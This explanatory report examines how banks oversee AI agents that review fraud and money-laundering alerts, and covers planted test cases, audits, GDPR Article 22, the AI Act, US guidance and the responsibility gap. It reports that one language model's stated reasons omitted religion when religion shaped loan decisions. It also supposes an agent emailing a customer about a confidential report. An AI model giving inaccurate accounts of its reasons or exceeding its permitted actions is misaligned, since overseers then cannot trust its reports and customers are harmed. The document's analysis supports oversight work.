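Reviewers rely on advice less when they must decide before seeing it, according to experiments cited in *Trusting the Tool*. A bank can show its investigators the evidence an agent has gathered, ask for a verdict, and only then reveal the agent's. This also produces a running record of how often the advice improves or worsens a decision. It takes time, because the investigator has to work through every case. The investigator can also still miss something the agent left out of the file, and so needs access to the original records.

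Asking the agent to explain itself is less dependable. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task from scratch. A reviewer could easily check a price if the agent linked to the page of the sales contract that gives it, but three paragraphs on why the family seems honest would be hard to check.

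Experiments support deciding first, while the case for planted test cases, audits and limits on caseload rests more on arithmetic. The bank plants a case by adding an alert with a known answer and a wrong recommendation to the ordinary queue. Planted cases directly test whether reviewers are paying attention, and give them a reason to stay alert when the agent is usually right. A reviewer who catches all of 30 planted mistakes probably misses fewer than 10% of such mistakes. But planted cases have to look real, and software must stop the verdicts from reaching actual customers. The bank can reuse old confirmed cases of card fraud, but it would mostly have to invent laundering cases, which would test only whether reviewers catch the kinds of laundering its staff can imagine.

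Planted cases test the reviewers but provide no information about alerts that never reach them. To check those alerts, the bank needs random audits, in which experienced investigators reopen closed alerts without knowing who or what closed them. If 0.4% of the 4,012 alerts the agent closed were frauds, an audit of 300 would find about one on average, too few to detect a small change in the rate. If an update raised the rate to 5%, the same audit would find about 15. The bank can add extra audits of suspicious groups, but it has to keep those results separate, since only the random audits give a fair estimate of the error rate.

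All the other methods depend on limiting caseloads, because a reviewer with three minutes for a case can't form an independent view of it. Suppose that halving the time for each alert saved the bank €12.50 but raised the reviewer's error rate from 10% to 20%. At the average fraud probability of 13.8%, the extra mistakes would cost about €57 per alert. When there are more referrals than staff can handle properly, the bank should therefore narrow the band of fraud probabilities it refers for review instead of rushing every case. Releasing a payment without review loses the bank only about €9 if the fraud probability is 0.05, compared with €231 if it is 0.2.

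## Who must answer for the decision in law

Suppose a bank lets a software agent act without referring the case to staff, and the agent closes the alert on the family's €40,000 deposit, freezes their account, or drafts a report about them to the authorities. In both the EU and the US, the bank answers for any of these actions, because customers can't sue software and regulators can't fine it. But whether the family can demand an explanation or a hearing depends on what the agent did and where the family lives.

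### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this right covers decisions with legal effects or a similarly significant impact. Freezing the account a family uses to pay rent very probably qualifies, but refusing a single €600 purchase probably doesn't. Closing an alert leaves the customer no worse off, so Article 22 hardly restricts it.

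There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if the customer explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it and protects the customer's interests. The GDPR's preamble gives fraud monitoring as an example of what such a law might authorise. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let the customer give their side, contest the decision and ask for a person to step in.

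A bank might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender couldn't explain it.

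The obligation to comply with Article 22 therefore falls on the agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

The same reasoning could apply inside a bank. In the last section's example, a reviewer accepted 952 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations. If the reviewer froze accounts mainly because the agent recommended it, a court might find that the agent had made the decisions. The rate of agreement wouldn't show whether this had happened, because a careful reviewer would also agree with a good agent most of the time. Verdicts that the reviewer recorded before seeing the agent's would be much better evidence.

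In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 so that a contract could justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it instead. EU lawmakers have, however, moved towards more human involvement in anti-money-laundering decisions. Under a 2024 regulation, most of which applies from July 2027, banks may use automated decisions, but a decision to refuse a customer or end the relationship requires meaningful human intervention. The customer can also ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report to the authorities.

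### What an explanation must contain

The CJEU ruled on explanations of automated decisions in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had reached its assessment. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

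The company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could follow it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a bank could tell the family that it would not have frozen their account if the buyer's name on the sales contract had matched the name on the payment. Torres and colleagues' counterfactual checks produce and test such statements.

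The words "actually applied" are hard to satisfy with a language model, because its stated reasons can leave out a factor that affected the decision. Claude Sonnet 4's reasons usually left out religion when it affected decisions on loan applications. A bank that only forwards the model's explanation therefore risks giving one that is easy to understand but legally inadequate.

Companies can't refuse to explain merely by calling their method a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

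### The AI Act's exception for fraud

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets stricter requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An annex lists the high-risk uses, including judging whether people are creditworthy, with an exception for detecting financial fraud.

The AI Act's *Recital 58* justifies the rule on credit scoring by pointing to discrimination and to people's need for money, housing and electricity. It then exempts fraud detection without giving a reason. A frozen account can cut a family off from money at least as thoroughly as a refused loan, so the exemption is hard to defend on the recital's own grounds. The best defence is probably that banks have to screen enormous numbers of payments quickly, and heavier duties might slow the adoption of systems that protect customers.

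The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) don't treat money laundering as financial fraud, so the fraud exception doesn't cover it. A system that only looks for laundering still falls outside the high-risk category, because it doesn't judge creditworthiness. But a system that combines the two tasks may be high-risk. An example is an agent that reads a customer's transactions and produces one risk score, which the bank intends to use both for laundering checks and for setting overdraft limits.

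Fraud detection is treated more strictly in public benefits than in banking. According to the European Commission's *Essential Services*, software that flags benefit claims for possible fraud is high-risk even if a human case handler then decides whether the claim is fraudulent. The Commission reasons that a flag can itself lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The Dutch childcare classifier worked this way. A bank's fraud detection system remains exempt, even though its alerts can also delay a customer's money.

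None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them for the uses in the annex from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will generally not cover systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities, however, must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

### US guidance that leaves out language models

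In common guidance dating from 2011, US banking regulators asked banks to test and monitor their models and have independent experts challenge them. A 2021 statement explained how the guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and the other two main banking agencies replaced both documents with the jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

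The new guidance keeps much of the old advice. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep checking it as products and customers change. This also applies to vendors' models, even if the code is secret. But the guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. That definition includes gradient-boosted trees but not fixed rules. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving".

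The guidance therefore covers the classifier in the pipeline that handled the €600 purchase, but not the blocking rules before it or the agent that investigates afterwards. The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. First National Bank of Omaha, with $34.6 billion, is just above that threshold, but the guidance does not cover the AI agents the bank uses for sanctions alerts and customer checks.

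Despite the exclusion, a bank with an agent has in practice much the same general duty to be careful as one with a classifier, but much less official advice on how to fulfil it. The guidance isn't enforceable even for classifiers, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act against any bank that breaks the law or manages model risk so badly that its practices become unsafe. The footnote leaves banks to work out suitable controls for excluded tools through their own risk management.

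More advice may follow. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including AI agents. The Daily Record (2026) noted in June, when it reported closer scrutiny of banks' AI, that such a request creates no new rules.

### Reporting a customer

In the US, banks have the legal duty to report suspicious transactions. The regulation doesn't require a person to write the report, so an AI agent may draft it, but examiners expect an individual or committee to have authority over the decision to file.

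A bank can break the law even if no one there suspects a crime, because its duty to report also applies when it has "reason to suspect" one. If an AI agent closes an alert that would have worried any competent investigator, the bank can't excuse itself by showing that no employee opened the file.

Reporting an innocent customer carries much less legal risk. Federal law protects banks and their staff from being sued by customers over these secret reports, which gives banks a reason to report too much. Suppose missing a reportable case costs a bank €100,000, preparing a report costs €50 and a mistaken report costs it nothing more. Reporting is then cheaper whenever the probability of a crime exceeds

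$$\frac{50}{100000}=0.0005$$

or one in 2,000. If an agent cuts the cost of a report to €5, the threshold falls to one in 20,000. Nearly all of the extra reports would be about innocent people, and the authorities would have to read them. A language model that drafts well could therefore make the system worse even if every report were accurate about the transactions.

### Refusing credit and blocking payments

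In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulation require a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to describe the factors the lender actually considered, which is close to the CJEU's test. A lender that uses a language model must meet the same standard as one that uses a scorecard.

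Many fraud blocks fall outside this duty. A payment from a current account usually involves no credit, and even with a credit card, refusing a single purchase at the point of sale generally isn't a refusal of credit under the regulation. If the bank blocks the €600 purchase, this law doesn't require it to give the cardholder a statement of reasons. The bank generally would have to give one if it rejected a card application on suspicion of a false identity or closed a credit account in good standing.

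The distinction makes some sense for a declined purchase, because the cardholder can phone the bank and try again. It protects people less well when a bank freezes a current account for weeks. A freeze can do more harm than a refused credit card, but the credit law doesn't require the bank to explain one.

### How records show what a bank knew

A bank that uses an AI agent creates many more records than one that relies on people. Each alert may leave a score, a list of queries, a page of reasoning, a recommendation and a record of how long a reviewer spent on it. The lawyers Gilfix and Gicqueau write in *How AI Fraud Alerts May Raise Banks' Elder Exploitation Risk* that these records may affect lawsuits over the exploitation of elderly customers, including arguments about what a bank knew before it released a payment.

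Suppose an elderly woman transfers €30,000 while a swindler coaches her by phone. An agent flags her answers as sounding rehearsed and estimates a 70% chance of fraud. A reviewer releases the payment after 40 seconds. If her family sues and obtains the records, they can show that the bank had a specific warning and barely considered it. Without the agent, they might have had only the transfer and an employee who no longer remembered the call.

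The same records could help the bank. If the agent had put the chance at 2% and the reviewer had phoned the customer and written down her explanation, the file would be good evidence that the bank took reasonable care.

It is harder to establish what a bank knew when nobody read the AI agent's warning. In 1987 a US appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury to treat the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. An AI agent isn't an employee, so the case doesn't settle whether a suspicion in its reasoning counts. But it would be odd if a bank could avoid knowing something by giving the work to software and not reading the results. An influence on a model's answer often appears in its reasoning but not in the answer itself, so a bank could end up in court with a suspicion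 on file that its investigators never saw.

This gives banks a reason to record less, for example by keeping an agent's conclusion and deleting its reasoning. But supervisors need that reasoning to find the agent's mistakes, and deleting records once a lawsuit is likely can lead to penalties. Confidentiality protects only some of the records banks keep. The US ban on revealing suspicious activity reports probably protects an agent's draft, but not the ordinary transaction records behind it.

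### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does, even if the law always requires someone to pay.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can know well enough how it will behave and can control it.
2. A machine that learns behaves in ways that neither its maker nor its operator can sufficiently predict or control.
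3. So neither of them is responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine can't be responsible either.
5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm it does.

The second premise describes a bank's agent fairly well. Most agents don't retrain themselves while working on cases, but they choose their own queries, and a provider can change the model without changing its name. Few people dispute the fourth premise for present systems, at least in law.

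The first premise is the weak point because it requires knowledge of each act. When the bank's agent closed 4,012 alerts, of which 16 were frauds, the bank couldn't have known which 16 the agent would get wrong. But if the bank had tested the agent properly, it would have expected roughly that number of errors, and it chose to accept them in exchange for the time saved. That choice was informed and under its control. Similarly, a bank can't predict which alert a tired investigator will close wrongly, but the law still generally holds it liable for mistakes its employees make in their work.

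An agent's unpredictability adds to a bank's responsibility at least as often as it removes it, because a bank that can't predict what an agent will do has more reason to limit what the agent can do. Tests reveal only the kinds of failure that testers look for, so an agent might do something nobody had considered, such as emailing a customer about a confidential report. The bank didn't knowingly accept that risk, but it did decide to give the agent access to email, and it could have withheld that access even without foreseeing this message.

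This reply works better for liability than for blame. The bank can compensate the customer, but its payment doesn't show that any person did wrong. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher called this a "retribution gap", where people want to punish someone who deserves it but there may be no such person. The bank may then blame someone who doesn't deserve it, such as the reviewer who had three minutes to check the agent's recommendation. Ben Green's warning that overseers can take the blame for a flawed algorithm applies here.

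Other companies can share the cost. A bank's contract may make the agent's vendor pay for certain failures, and the vendor may have a similar contract with the model's developer. These contracts settle who finally pays, but customers shouldn't have to trace a mistake through three companies before anyone answers them. Naming a responsible institution is also only a start. In the Post Office scandal, the Post Office was plainly answerable for its prosecutions, but subpostmasters couldn't get the records they needed to prove it wrong.

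### Whether language models need separate rules

Most of these laws apply the same way whatever software the bank uses. In the table, "covered" means that the law applies to a decision a bank makes with that kind of software.

| Law | Fixed rule | Classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI Act's high-risk duties, for detecting fraud only | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
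| AI Act's high-risk duties, for judging creditworthiness | Usually not covered | Covered | Covered |
| US model-risk guidance of 2026 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| US duty to report suspicious activity | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Only the US guidance separates language models from classifiers, and that distinction is already unclear. A bank that scored payments with a small language model trained to output a probability, like Visa's, would be using a type of technology the guidance excludes to produce the kind of quantitative estimate it covers.

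There is a reasonable case for testing agents under different rules from classifiers. Testers need to run an agent repeatedly and check what it left out, and guidance written for classifiers covers little of this.

It is much harder to justify giving customers different rights depending on the software. A customer whose account is frozen suffers the same harm whether a fixed rule or an agent froze it, and a law that covered only artificial intelligence would not have helped the people Robodebt wrongly pursued. A bank should therefore owe customers the same duties for the same decision whatever software it uses, although its tests should vary with the software. The regulators could have extended the main principles of their guidance to agents straight away, since independent challenge and comparison with real outcomes aren't specific to classifiers. Few outcomes are known in money laundering,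 but that is as much a problem for the classifiers the guidance covers as for the agents it leaves out.
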